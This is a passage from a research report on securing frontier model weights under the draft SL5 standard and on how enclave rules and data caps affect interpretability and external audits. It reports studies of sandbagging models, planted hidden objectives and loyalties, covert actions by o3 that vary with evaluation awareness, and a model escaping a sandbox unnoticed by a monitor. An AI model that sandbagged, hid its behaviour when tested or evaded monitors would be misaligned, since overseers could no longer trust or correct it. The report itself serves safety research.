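A developer can limit the number, precision and kind of measurements an auditor receives. For example, it could stop the attack by Carlini and colleagues from determining a model's width by providing fewer complete lists of token scores than the width itself. But a model produces one such list for every token, so with a width of 8,192, an auditor would reach this limit after about sixteen 500-token answers, and most statistical studies need far more.

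The auditor can have more measurements if they are rounded or have noise added. Carlini and colleagues note that enough noise would prevent their attack but could make the outputs less useful. An auditor could still detect large effects, but might miss a slight change in the model's behaviour when it recognises a test.

Restricting the kind of measurement can reduce the data leaving the enclave the most. At two bytes per number, the activations of one layer with a width of 8,192 are 16 kilobytes per token. A linear probe running inside the enclave could reduce them to a single score, such as an estimate of whether the model is being deceptive. But the auditor would have to know in advance what to look for, and could not search the activations for anything unexpected.

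Withholding log-probabilities also limits outside checks on a model. Finlayson and colleagues used them in 2024 to check from outside whether a provider had made certain kinds of changes to its model. In 2025 they proposed that a trusted third party could use them to confirm which model had produced a disputed output. Without gradients, auditors lose an efficient way to search for inputs that trigger harmful behaviour and have to rely more on trial and error.

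## The strictest published security standard and its effect on interpretability research

Enclaves, split keys and output limits each protect weights at one point. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a preliminary draft by Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati and four colleagues, is the most specific public plan for combining such measures across a company. It turns RAND's highest security level into rules for buildings, networks, chips and staff. Interpretability researchers could still study the most sensitive models under these rules but would have to give up some of their usual ways of working.

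### Who wrote the draft and which attacker it assumes

Members of the SL5 Task Force, which began in March 2025 as a project of a non-profit organisation, wrote the draft. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, Thiergart leads the task force with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. About 100 people work on its technical side, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The draft thanks Anthropic's deputy head of information security, a leader of OpenAI's security team, and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, but notes that the people it thanks do not necessarily endorse its contents.

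The assumed attacker has years to spend on the operation, a budget of up to $1 billion, a state's infrastructure, and the equivalent of 1,000 experts who are years ahead of publicly known techniques. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features.

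The draft by Thiergart and colleagues supplements a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency, adding what SL5 would require for each control. NIST's own guidance for this field is much less specific. NIST's July 2026 draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, analyses threats and offers basic recommendations.

The strictest rules apply to "covered models", those that a developer judges to have passed a capability threshold. The main intended case is a company close to fully automating its AI research. The standard cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028, which leaves little or no time between the arrival of such models and the target date. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the default path, AI research will probably reach that point before any company reaches SL5.

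### How a Weight Enclave works

The draft describes two nested zones. The outer zone, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any external network. It can include several sites, such as a data centre and an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links. The Weight Enclaves are inside this network and contain every system with direct access to a covered model's weights. A Weight Enclave is much larger than a processor enclave and may contain thousands of chips, each with its own hardware protection.

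Each Weight Enclave must fit in one building and may not have a direct network connection to another enclave. Its chips run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. A hardware device limits how fast data can leave, so that even an undetected thief would need too long to get the weights out. Two people must approve operations on the weights, and at least one must be a "custodian" with the highest of five clearance levels. The rooms have no windows, wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

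Thiergart and colleagues list interpretability research, along with training, inference and fine-tuning, as work that needs direct access to the weights, and they put all four inside the Weight Enclave. They describe the enclave's isolation as a way to protect the weights while this work continues.

The draft is stricter about daily work than RAND's 2024 report, which would let some people handle the weights directly. Under the draft, a person on the isolated network can use the weights only through programs that others have approved. If the review process and the hardware work as intended, researchers can run computations on the weights without reading them.

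A newer SL5 design would be even harder for researchers to use. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centers that only run finished models, with fixed software and data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. An interpretability team could hardly develop new methods on a system whose software never changes. RAND believes companies could build these data centers today with proven technology, but accepts that the constraints limit their general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

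### What the rules would change for researchers

Interpretability researchers often work in a notebook, a program in which they run a few lines of code, look at the result and decide what to run next. The draft prohibits interactive coding environments inside Weight Enclaves and requires all code to be tested and signed before it enters. A researcher might normally make 40 small changes in an afternoon, each based on the result of the last. If each change took one working day to approve, the same investigation would take eight weeks. Any slowdown from the protected hardware would add to that delay.

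AI agents would face the same queue, because they too would need signed code to examine a covered model's activations. The draft allows covered models to write and run research experiments without full human review, but only in confined environments outside the Weight Enclaves. Since agents can write code much faster than people can review it, automating interpretability research could make the queue longer.

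Checking programs one at a time isn't enough, because an attacker could combine several harmless operations into a harmful one. One approved operation might copy a block of numbers into a temporary store, and another might send out whatever the store contains. Thiergart and colleagues suggest either having the chip's firmware check that operations run in an approved order, or fusing several operations into one block and verifying that the block can't leak data, alone or in combination.

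Both remedies suit work that repeats the same steps, but interpretability researchers keep changing the steps. They might record activations after layer 40 one day and alter layer 60 the next. The draft lists as an open question whether such checks are feasible for interpretability, as well as for training, inference and fine-tuning.

Getting test material into the network could also be slow. All external data, including prompts and evaluation sets, would have to pass through a separate staging area, where software looks for malicious content such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training). Safety researchers often need these prompts to see what happens inside a model when a jailbreak works. Human reviewers could release material that the software had quarantined, but this would add a second queue. The screening would also be unreliable, since according to the standard,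 today's best detection methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

The rules on personnel might be the most disruptive. Every terminal on the SL5 Network has to be in a secure room, and anyone without the highest clearance needs a continuous escort there. Read literally, these rules would require a researcher to have that clearance or an escort even to work on a less sensitive model in the outer zone. This may not be the intent, since the standard describes the highest level as one for people who look after the weights. The standard also leaves open how to screen people who are not US citizens to an equivalent level. Thiergart said in 2025 that an extremely high proportion of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, and that the US clearance process is too slow for AI companies.

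### How much data can leave

The cap relies on the size of the weights, which MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* puts at hundreds of gigabytes or more for a frontier model. Thiergart and colleagues state that the cap assumes the weights are substantially larger than the outputs people need. If they aren't, the company needs other controls. The draft doesn't set a figure for the cap because the right one depends on the model's size and the threat.

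Interpretability research can easily break this assumption. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a model's weights fill one terabyte and the cap on outgoing data is one megabit per second. A terabyte is eight million megabits, so copying the weights out would take eight million seconds, or about 93 days.

Suppose the model has 100 layers and each layer produces 16,384 two-byte numbers for every token. That is about 3.3 megabytes of activations per token. A million tokens, roughly the length of several long novels, would produce 3.3 terabytes, more than three times the size of the weights.

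| What leaves the Weight Enclave | Size | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| The complete weights | 1 TB | 93 days |
| Activations from all layers, for a million tokens | 3.3 TB | 303 days |
| Activations from one layer, for a million tokens | 33 GB | 3 days |
| One two-byte probe score per token, for a million tokens | 2 MB | 16 seconds |

A real cap would probably have to be tighter, because a thief who could compress the weights sixteenfold could extract them in about six days. RAND's 2024 suggestion for SL3 is to keep total output below 1 percent of the weights per year, or about 2.5 kilobits per second for this model. At that rate, exporting the recordings from a single layer would take more than three years, but exporting the million probe scores would still take less than two hours.

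Published work on a real model involved even more data. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes recording the activations of one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, over three billion tokens. The recordings filled about 33 terabytes after compression. At one megabit per second, they would take more than eight years to leave a Weight Enclave.

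Goodfire needed that much data to train a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that breaks activations into components that people can often interpret. According to Goodfire, tens of millions of tokens are enough for a small model, but a model this large needs billions because it encodes more concepts and finer distinctions. The cap will therefore become more of an obstacle as models grow, unless the analysis is done inside the secure environment.

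The draft advises companies to put systems that need a lot of data inside the Weight Enclave, and to summarise results there before sending them out. A company could store the 33 terabytes next to the model, train the autoencoder there and release only charts, averages and short lists of components. If a summary raised a new question, the company's researchers could run another signed program on the full recording. This would take longer than opening the file on their own machines, but no data would be lost.

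The draft requires encrypted physical media for transfers above the cap, such as those between two Weight Enclaves. Someone with the right approvals could therefore carry a disk of activations or weights out of the building. The hardware cap does not limit these transfers, so protection depends on the people who approve and carry the disks.

The cap could also deprive researchers of "thinking tokens", the easily read reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest stripping these tokens to save bandwidth. At about four bytes per token, a 10,000-token record would take only a third of a second to send at one megabit per second. The total could be a problem, though, because 10,000 agents writing 50 tokens per second each would produce 16 times as much data as that cap allows.

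A company can strip the reasoning from outputs that leave the secure environment without deleting it. It could store complete records inside and release samples to researchers who want to compare what a model writes with its activations. The draft sets no retention period for these records, though incident investigators may also depend on them.

### Which research fits and which suffers

Much of the work at an AI company may not need direct access to the weights. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* discusses this possibility in relation to Tinker, a service for training models remotely. The user chooses the training data and the loss function, and the service runs each training step on its own servers. Training changes a small set of add-on weights, which the user can download, and leaves the main model's weights unchanged. Redwood Research, an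 AI safety organisation that had early access to Tinker, thinks AI companies should use similar services internally.

The author's informed guess is that 90 percent of researchers who fine-tune models at frontier companies do so on machines that can read the weights. The author argues that most could work without that access if they used a service like Tinker. Others could use small models or early, less capable versions of large ones, for example to make training faster or to test new training algorithms. The main exception is research on the internals of frontier models. Even if a tenth of researchers still needed direct access, the author would consider this a big improvement, because the security team could concentrate on them.

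A lockdown is therefore likely to disrupt interpretability more than any other field, but interpretability tasks vary widely. The table applies the draft's rules to five of them.

| Research task | How well it fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running a fixed probe on many answers | Well | One signed program, and only a score per token has to leave |
| Repeating a standard steering test with new settings | Well | The code stays the same and the results are short |
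| Training a sparse autoencoder | Fairly well | The method is established, but terabytes must stay inside |
| Exploratory debugging | Badly | Each step depends on the last result, and notebooks are not allowed |
| Developing a new tool | Badly | The code changes often and needs approval each time |

Goodfire's project shows why a new tool needs so many changes. To run the model fast enough, its engineers used software that spreads the computation across eight GPUs, mixes tokens from unrelated texts and cuts long texts into pieces. They modified that software to capture activations where the GPUs combine their results, copy them out without delaying the model, and later work out which text each one came from. On ten servers, the finished system could process three billion tokens in six hours. It could have run within a Weight Enclave's rules, but the engineers would have needed a signature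 for every version they tried while building it.

Exploratory work matters most when a model does something unexpected, which a fixed probe may miss. The draft's restrictions would therefore interfere more with the search for unfamiliar problems than with routine monitoring.

### What security specialists expect it to cost

Public statements about lost productivity come mostly from people who want stronger security. Thiergart warned in the 2025 talk that the extreme separation of information in US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" at an AI company, and that it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to a data centre in the desert. The draft partly reflects these concerns by letting researchers work from remote offices and allowing fast prototyping outside the Weight Enclaves, but it also adopts much of the government's approach to secure rooms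 and clearances.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the top levels of protection for research insights involve "major organizational trade-offs", including isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an overview for people considering work in the field, reports in a single line that security teams at AI companies are pursuing more security while trying to avoid slowing development.

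Competition makes that balance harder to strike. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if its rivals don't follow. Nevo proposes developing the necessary tools now and deciding later whether to use them, since having the option doesn't in itself slow anyone down. Nevo suggests rate limits and vetted interfaces for most access to weights, and isolated networks for the most flexible kinds of work. A company that followed this advice would let researchers use notebooks for exploratory interpretability on an isolated network rather than ban them.

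None of these statements includes a measurement, and there seems to be no published trial of an interpretability team working under the draft's rules. The eight-week delay in the example above depends on how long each approval takes. If each took ten minutes, the 40 changes would add less than seven hours of waiting.

### Ways to reduce the friction

A company could have its security team review a library of common interpretability tools once and sign it. Researchers could then choose the layer, the prompts and the probe without submitting new code. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a partial precedent. Researchers use NNsight, a programming library, to write experiments on a model's internals, and NDIF, a shared service, runs those experiments on large models. The project aims to give researchers access to models and computing power, so its success is evidence that remote interpretability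 is practical, but not that it can withstand a state's hackers.

In August 2026, the interpretability platform Neuronpedia announced a standardized interpretability engine on its blog, *The Residual Stream*. If many researchers used such an engine, a security team could in principle review that one piece of software instead of a different set of scripts from each researcher.

A signed library still needs careful design because, as RAND warned in 2024, repeated calls to a harmless-looking tool can expose the weights. The library would have to track how much data each person and project takes out in total, and the hardware cap would limit the damage if that tracking failed. More flexible tools help more with unexpected problems, but it is harder to verify that nobody can misuse them.

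Researchers could also develop new tools on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The draft keeps less sensitive models outside the Weight Enclaves, so researchers could still use notebooks with them and would need approval only for the finished tool. Goodfire's work on Kimi K2 Thinking shows that this is possible with a trillion-parameter model, which presents many of the same practical difficulties as a secret one. This is probably the best solution for tool development, but it helps less with debugging, because a strange behaviour may occur only in the locked-away model.

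The length of the review queue matters most for work that must happen inside. A company could give small changes to a reviewed tool a quick check and reserve full review for code that reads weights or sends out new kinds of data. AI reviewers might shorten the wait further, although Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers could write malicious code specifically to fool the AI reviewers.

*Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a post addressed to heads of information security, recommends testing restrictions on access to model weights before a lockdown is urgent. A company would offer its engineers a secure way to use the weights, perhaps by submitting code changes for approval, and ask for feedback. If they complained of "too much friction", they could return to their old methods while the security team improved the system. A company that waited for an emergency would have to force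 its researchers to use whatever it could build quickly.

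## What auditors find with and without access to a model's internals

A lockdown's delays and data caps mainly affect work with a model's internals. If auditors could find dangerous behaviour just as well by asking questions and reading the answers, a lockdown would do little to hinder outside scrutiny. Since late 2025, several teams have tested this by planting hidden behaviours in models and comparing methods for finding them. Well-designed questioning often did better than tools that read activations. Questioning did worst when the model gave no honest account of its reasoning. In one experiment, a little extra training worked better than either method.

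### The argument over black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than send a model inputs and study its outputs, a position that later experiments tested. At the time, outside auditors of leading models could do little more than that. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue that a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures such as backdoors, which are behaviours that only a hidden trigger sets off. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without correcting the underlying flaw. Auditors with access to gradients can search for harmful inputs more efficiently, and auditors who can fine-tune the model can bring out abilities that it doesn't normally show.

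The paper distinguishes this white-box access from "outside-the-box" access, which is information about how a developer built and uses the model. It includes training data, code, documentation, internal test results and technical help from staff. Auditors can use it to trace a problem to a particular dataset or design tests for a suspected weakness. A developer can still hand over documents when the weights are locked, so limiting one kind of access need not limit the other.

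Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison, it allows every technique that full white-box access allows, including interpretability and fine-tuning. The best-known argument for deeper access therefore doesn't require auditors to hold the weights. Some staff of the evaluation company Apollo Research co-wrote the paper, and the company made the same point in its summary, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). The summary suggested either software that runs an evaluator's algorithms on the model's internals without letting the evaluator copy those internals, or visits to a secure room.

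A practising auditor of algorithms rejected all five of the paper's main criticisms of black-box methods. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), mathbabe argues that the auditor's job is to decide whether a system is harming people, and that the engineers who repair it can find out why. An auditor who did both would have a conflict of interest. mathbabe also avoids guessing at inputs by using all the available records of how a system treated real people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes the milder position that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. One reason it gives is that the outputs are guaranteed to show how the system would behave in practice.

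These arguments suit a hiring or medical system with years of recorded decisions. An unreleased frontier model has no such record, and its worst behaviour may occur only in situations that nobody has thought to test. The guarantee also fails if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

### A game of deliberate underperformance

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Researchers at Anthropic ran an influential early game in 2025 on a model with a hidden objective. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, then led a harder game on sandbagging. The attacking "red team" also prepared decoys, harmless models with odd habits meant to attract suspicion (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*).

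The red team submitted five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers, 70-billion-parameter models that imitated a much smaller model unless the input contained a secret password. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak did so only on hacking challenges. The other three models were harmless. To win, the blue team of three or four auditors had to be at least 90 percent confident that Cedar and Oak were each sandbagging, and no more than 50 percent confident that any harmless model was. It also had to support its accusations with understandable evidence.

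In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply linear probes trained to detect deception. It classified only Oak correctly. It accused all three harmless models and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. One of these harmless models, Yew, was a copy of the small model padded with layers that did nothing, but the team was 95 percent confident that it was sandbagging.

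The activation probes had actually pointed to Cedar, scoring it clearly higher than the other models across many tasks. But the auditors couldn't establish that the probes were measuring deception, so they gave the scores little weight. They had some reason for caution, because the red team had trained two models to overuse double negatives and repeat the options in multiple-choice questions, and these harmless habits set off the probes.

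In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It trained a suspected model on one correct solution to a task, written by a stronger model, and measured how much the suspected model improved. Cedar improved so much that the team raised its confidence that Cedar was sandbagging from 25 to 96 percent. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly. It had no time to train Oak on the hacking challenges, and its confidence that Oak was sandbagging fell to 49 percent.

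Taylor and colleagues later found that training Oak on a single demonstration would have raised its hacking score by 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13, so some of the 35-point gain was probably new learning. The same training raised a harmless model's score on a science test by 10 points, and the blue team continued to suspect that model. Fine-tuning was therefore better at restoring a hidden ability than at proving that a model had hidden one.

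The experiment included only ten models, counting those in an easier trial game, and one blue team, so it can't provide reliable detection rates. The red team trained the models directly to underperform, which may be easier to undo than sandbagging that develops without such training. But sandbagging of the latter kind might be easier to spot, because a model could write down its plan to sandbag, while these models could underperform without planning to. The rules also barred the red team from training models specifically to defeat white-box tools, which a dishonest developer could do.

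### Questioning against internal tools

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing methods on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the model not to confess in two ways, which produced 56 models. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

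| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, many prompts at once | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, many prompts at once | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, many prompts at once | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Petri, a set of automated test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

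In text completion, the model continues a plain piece of text instead of answering in a chat. In prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer. The best tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts for these techniques. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Neither technique exposes the model's internal numbers, but both need more control over the input than a chat window gives, because they get around the format in which the model has learned to keep its secret.

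White-box tools raised the average success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made little difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations, and they often made results worse on models with the stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any group.

The investigator was responsible for some of this failure. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes ignored relevant evidence the tools had brought up, mistook it for noise or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. A stronger investigator might do better with the same tools. A developer could cite these results to justify refusing access to activations, but they are better evidence about current methods than about what activations contain.

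The model's own explanations can distort such comparisons. If a white-box tool helps an auditor find a behaviour the model would have described when asked, the tool seems more useful than it is. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. A rule might be to break a safety policy when oversight is low and logging is off. A third of the models explained their true rule, another third confidently described a false one, and the rest learned no explanation. An AI auditor saw ten decisions by each model and had to predict its other decisions.

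When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, gradient-based methods made the predictions 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate, while sparse autoencoders and two other popular tools gave no reliable benefit. Further analysis suggested that this was because gradients tended to track the facts that changed the model's decision, while the other tools mostly showed which facts were in the input. A search for better methods, using 78 automated experiments, improved only slightly on gradients.

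Zhong and colleagues also proved that any tool that uses a model's internals can improve accuracy by at most √(*I*/2). Here *I* is the information the tool adds about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from the model's earlier decisions and explanations. A gain of 5 percentage points requires an *I* of at least 0.005 nats, or about 0.007 bits. If questioning has already revealed everything relevant, *I* is zero and the tool can't help.

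*How to train your model organism* (2026) provides similar evidence from audits of models with planted biases in clinical decisions. The more often a model mentioned its bias in its written reasoning, the more often black-box auditors found the bias by questioning the model, with a correlation of 0.79.

### What auditors gain from context

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors looked for a model's hidden loyalty to a particular party. Five black-box techniques never detected it, even after the auditors learned which situation triggered it. Detection rose modestly when the auditors instead knew which party the model served. The results show how much an audit can depend on a fact that a training document, a contract or a member of staff might reveal, but not whether access to the model's activations would have helped.

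Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late to catch problems that arise while the developer is using earlier versions internally. It also notes that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. It recommends that some outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Much of this access is outside-the-box, and locking the weights would not remove it unless the company also restricted who may enter its offices and networks.

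All the planted-behaviour experiments share a weakness. Researchers planted the behaviours through narrow extra training, which may leave traces that a behaviour acquired in ordinary training would not. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary considerably with the training method, and that it is unclear whether a tool's benefit carries over to naturally occurring behaviour.

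### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, gives auditors another reason to want internal access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the organisation AVERI, argues that a deceptive model that recognises tests could behave well in every test and differently after release. More tests of the same kind would then add little evidence.

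Apollo's main example comes from an experiment it ran with OpenAI on the company's o3 model, which writes out its reasoning before acting. The researchers edited that reasoning and counted how often the model took covert actions, which in these tests were a sign of scheming. The rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent when they deleted passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent when they inserted such passages. The model's belief about being tested therefore affected its behaviour, and an ordinary test would have understated the problem. The researchers needed to edit the reasoning text, which customers normally can't do, but they didn't need access to the model's activations.

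Apollo asks for access to the model's full written reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. It also wants evaluators to be able to steer a model away from thinking it is in a test, if the developer's own staff can. It proposes protected, isolated environments for the most sensitive work and doesn't ask for a copy of the weights. Apollo evaluates models for frontier developers and would benefit from such rules, but the o3 result doesn't depend on its policy position.

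AISI's findings make reliance on outputs look riskier. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) attributes this conclusion to its pre-release model tests.

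In 96 percent of runs in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Auditors can therefore no longer assume that a model takes a test scenario for real use. The figure doesn't show how often the model believed it was being tested or changed its behaviour.

Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. In a simulation with weak security, Mythos 5.2 escaped from its restricted environment without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent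 excludes refusals, which made up 64 percent of all runs even though the model's safeguards were switched off. The monitor saw only the model's actions, not its reasoning. It still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where a harmful act requires long reasoning.

### How developers look for unspoken awareness

Anthropic has used internal measurements to look for evaluation awareness that a model doesn't put into words. According to Apollo's summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested 0.8 percent of the time, while probes and a tool that translates activations into words found unspoken signs of awareness 6.5 percent of the time. In separate work with a newer translation tool, a natural language autoencoder, Anthropic found such signs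 in 16 percent of the tool's explanations even though the model never mentioned a test. If these readings are right, an auditor with only the written reasoning would have missed most of the awareness.

However, there is no independent way to check what the model had recognised, and in AISI's game even double negatives could set off a probe. Steering provides better evidence because researchers change the model's internals and observe the effect. When Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. Steering can also mislead, since it may disturb more than the intended pattern. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty made the investigator much less successful.

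For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave an AI investigator interpretability tools and had a second model score each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked the audited model's awareness of being tested to something it did. Anthropic reported such scores for 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The 43 percent and AISI's 96 percent measure different things, so they don't conflict.

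cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company's report hardly says how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A reader can't tell how much to discount the good results. Anthropic itself is cautious about these measurements. The limitations listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, include the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. Outsiders can't settle the matter without being able to repeat the steering or measure the activations themselves.

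### Whether auditors need to hold the weights

The kinds of access that have helped auditors differ greatly in what would have to leave a locked system.

| Access | Benefit shown so far | What would have to come out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts outside the chat format | Highest success rates in AuditBench | Text |
| Editing the written reasoning | Showed that test awareness changed o3's behaviour | Text |
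| Fine-tuning on chosen examples | Revealed abilities that sandbagging models hid | Text or test scores |
| Gradients | 3 to 5 points when explanations were missing or false | One score per input fact |
| Activations | Mixed: pointed to Cedar and to unspoken awareness, with false alarms | Probe scores or short descriptions |
| Steering | Some misaligned behaviour appeared when awareness was suppressed | Text |
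| Documents and staff | Modest gain once auditors knew whom a model served | Nothing from the model |

None of these benefits required an auditor to read the weights. The blue team in AISI's game received the weight files, but it used them to run prompts, probes and fine-tuning, all of which a developer could offer through an interface. Raw gradients would be the most dangerous thing to release, but Pando's gradient tool reduced them to one score for each of ten facts in each of ten inputs, so a whole audit needed only a hundred scores.

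Anyone who compared the weights of Yew, the padded copy, with those of the small reference model would probably have noticed that they matched, but the game's rules forbade the auditors to work out which models the red team had started from. Even this comparison could run inside a secure system and report only how similar the two files were.

Holding the weights does make auditors more independent, an advantage these experiments didn't measure. An auditor who works through a developer's interface has to trust that the interface is running the right model and returning its true activations. Attestation could replace some of that trust if the audit tools ran in an enclave.

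De facto white-box access, as Casper and colleagues define it, lets an auditor run anything, including the freely chosen loss functions that RAND warned about. That freedom is much harder for a developer to offer safely than a fixed set of tools. But several of the standard internal tools found little in AuditBench and Pando, so auditors may need room to invent better ones.

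## Trials of evaluating a model inside an enclave

Running an auditor's tests inside an enclave could keep the weights from the auditor and the test questions from the developer. Teams have tried this with small public models, with a commercial Google model and with an open-weight model of about 744 billion parameters. In the Google trial, both sides had real secrets to protect, but the evaluators received only the model's written answers. The trial with the 744-billion-parameter model recorded activations, but that model's weights were already public.

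### Why evaluators need secrecy too

An evaluator who tests a closed model through the developer's ordinary service sends every question to the developer in readable form. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that this weakens the evaluation, and that most work on outside access has considered only the developer's secrets. They call it a privacy problem when one side needs information that the other wants to hide, and a mutual privacy problem when this happens in both directions. For example, an evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the developer is reluctant to share. The developer may want to know what the evaluator will run on its model, but the evaluator wants to hide the questions and scoring.

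Evaluators have several reasons to keep their tests secret. Questions that end up in a model's training data no longer measure how well it handles unfamiliar problems. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues (2024) that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. A test of hacking skills may also contain dangerous information. A developer that knows how an evaluator scores answers can build its model to suit the scoring. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a developer could also train a model to underperform, or to behave safely, only on the tasks in a known test.

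Evaluators mostly rely on contracts and promises not to log their questions. Some withhold their best material. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3, which was tested only on the "semi-private" part of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI, not the part the benchmark's makers keep fully secret.

Evaluators also need to know which version of a model they are testing. A developer has a commercial incentive to submit a cautious version for evaluation and sell a more useful one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it. In an enclave, a hash of the weights could serve as the identifier.

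Secret questions stop a developer from preparing a model for them, but they don't stop the model from recognising a test.

The trials differ mainly in whether the model was secret and in what the evaluator could measure.

| Trial | Model | Hardware | What the evaluator could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute, 2024 | GPT-2, public | NVIDIA H100 with AMD SEV-SNP, on Microsoft Azure | The result of running five rows of test data |
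| University of Cambridge, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B, open-weight | AWS Nitro Enclaves, without a GPU | One overall result per test |
| Google, AVERI and Singapore's institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, closed | One H100 with Intel TDX, on Google Cloud | The model's written answers |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1, open-weight | Eight NVIDIA H200s | Activations |

### The 2024 rehearsal with public data

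*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a trial by OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and AISI. The model and test data were both public, so no secrets were at risk. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had published years before, instead of one of its own. AISI supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, instead of a confidential test.

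Each organisation kept its file on its own server, next to a mock version with the same format and invented contents. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock files and submitted it with rules for its inputs, outputs and run conditions. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code without seeing each other's real data. The enclave then received both files over encrypted channels, ran the code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down. OpenMined's software, PySyft, coordinated these steps.

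The researcher could see GPT-2's full architecture. This didn't matter because GPT-2 is public, but Trask and colleagues wrote that a realistic audit would have to hide parts of the architecture.

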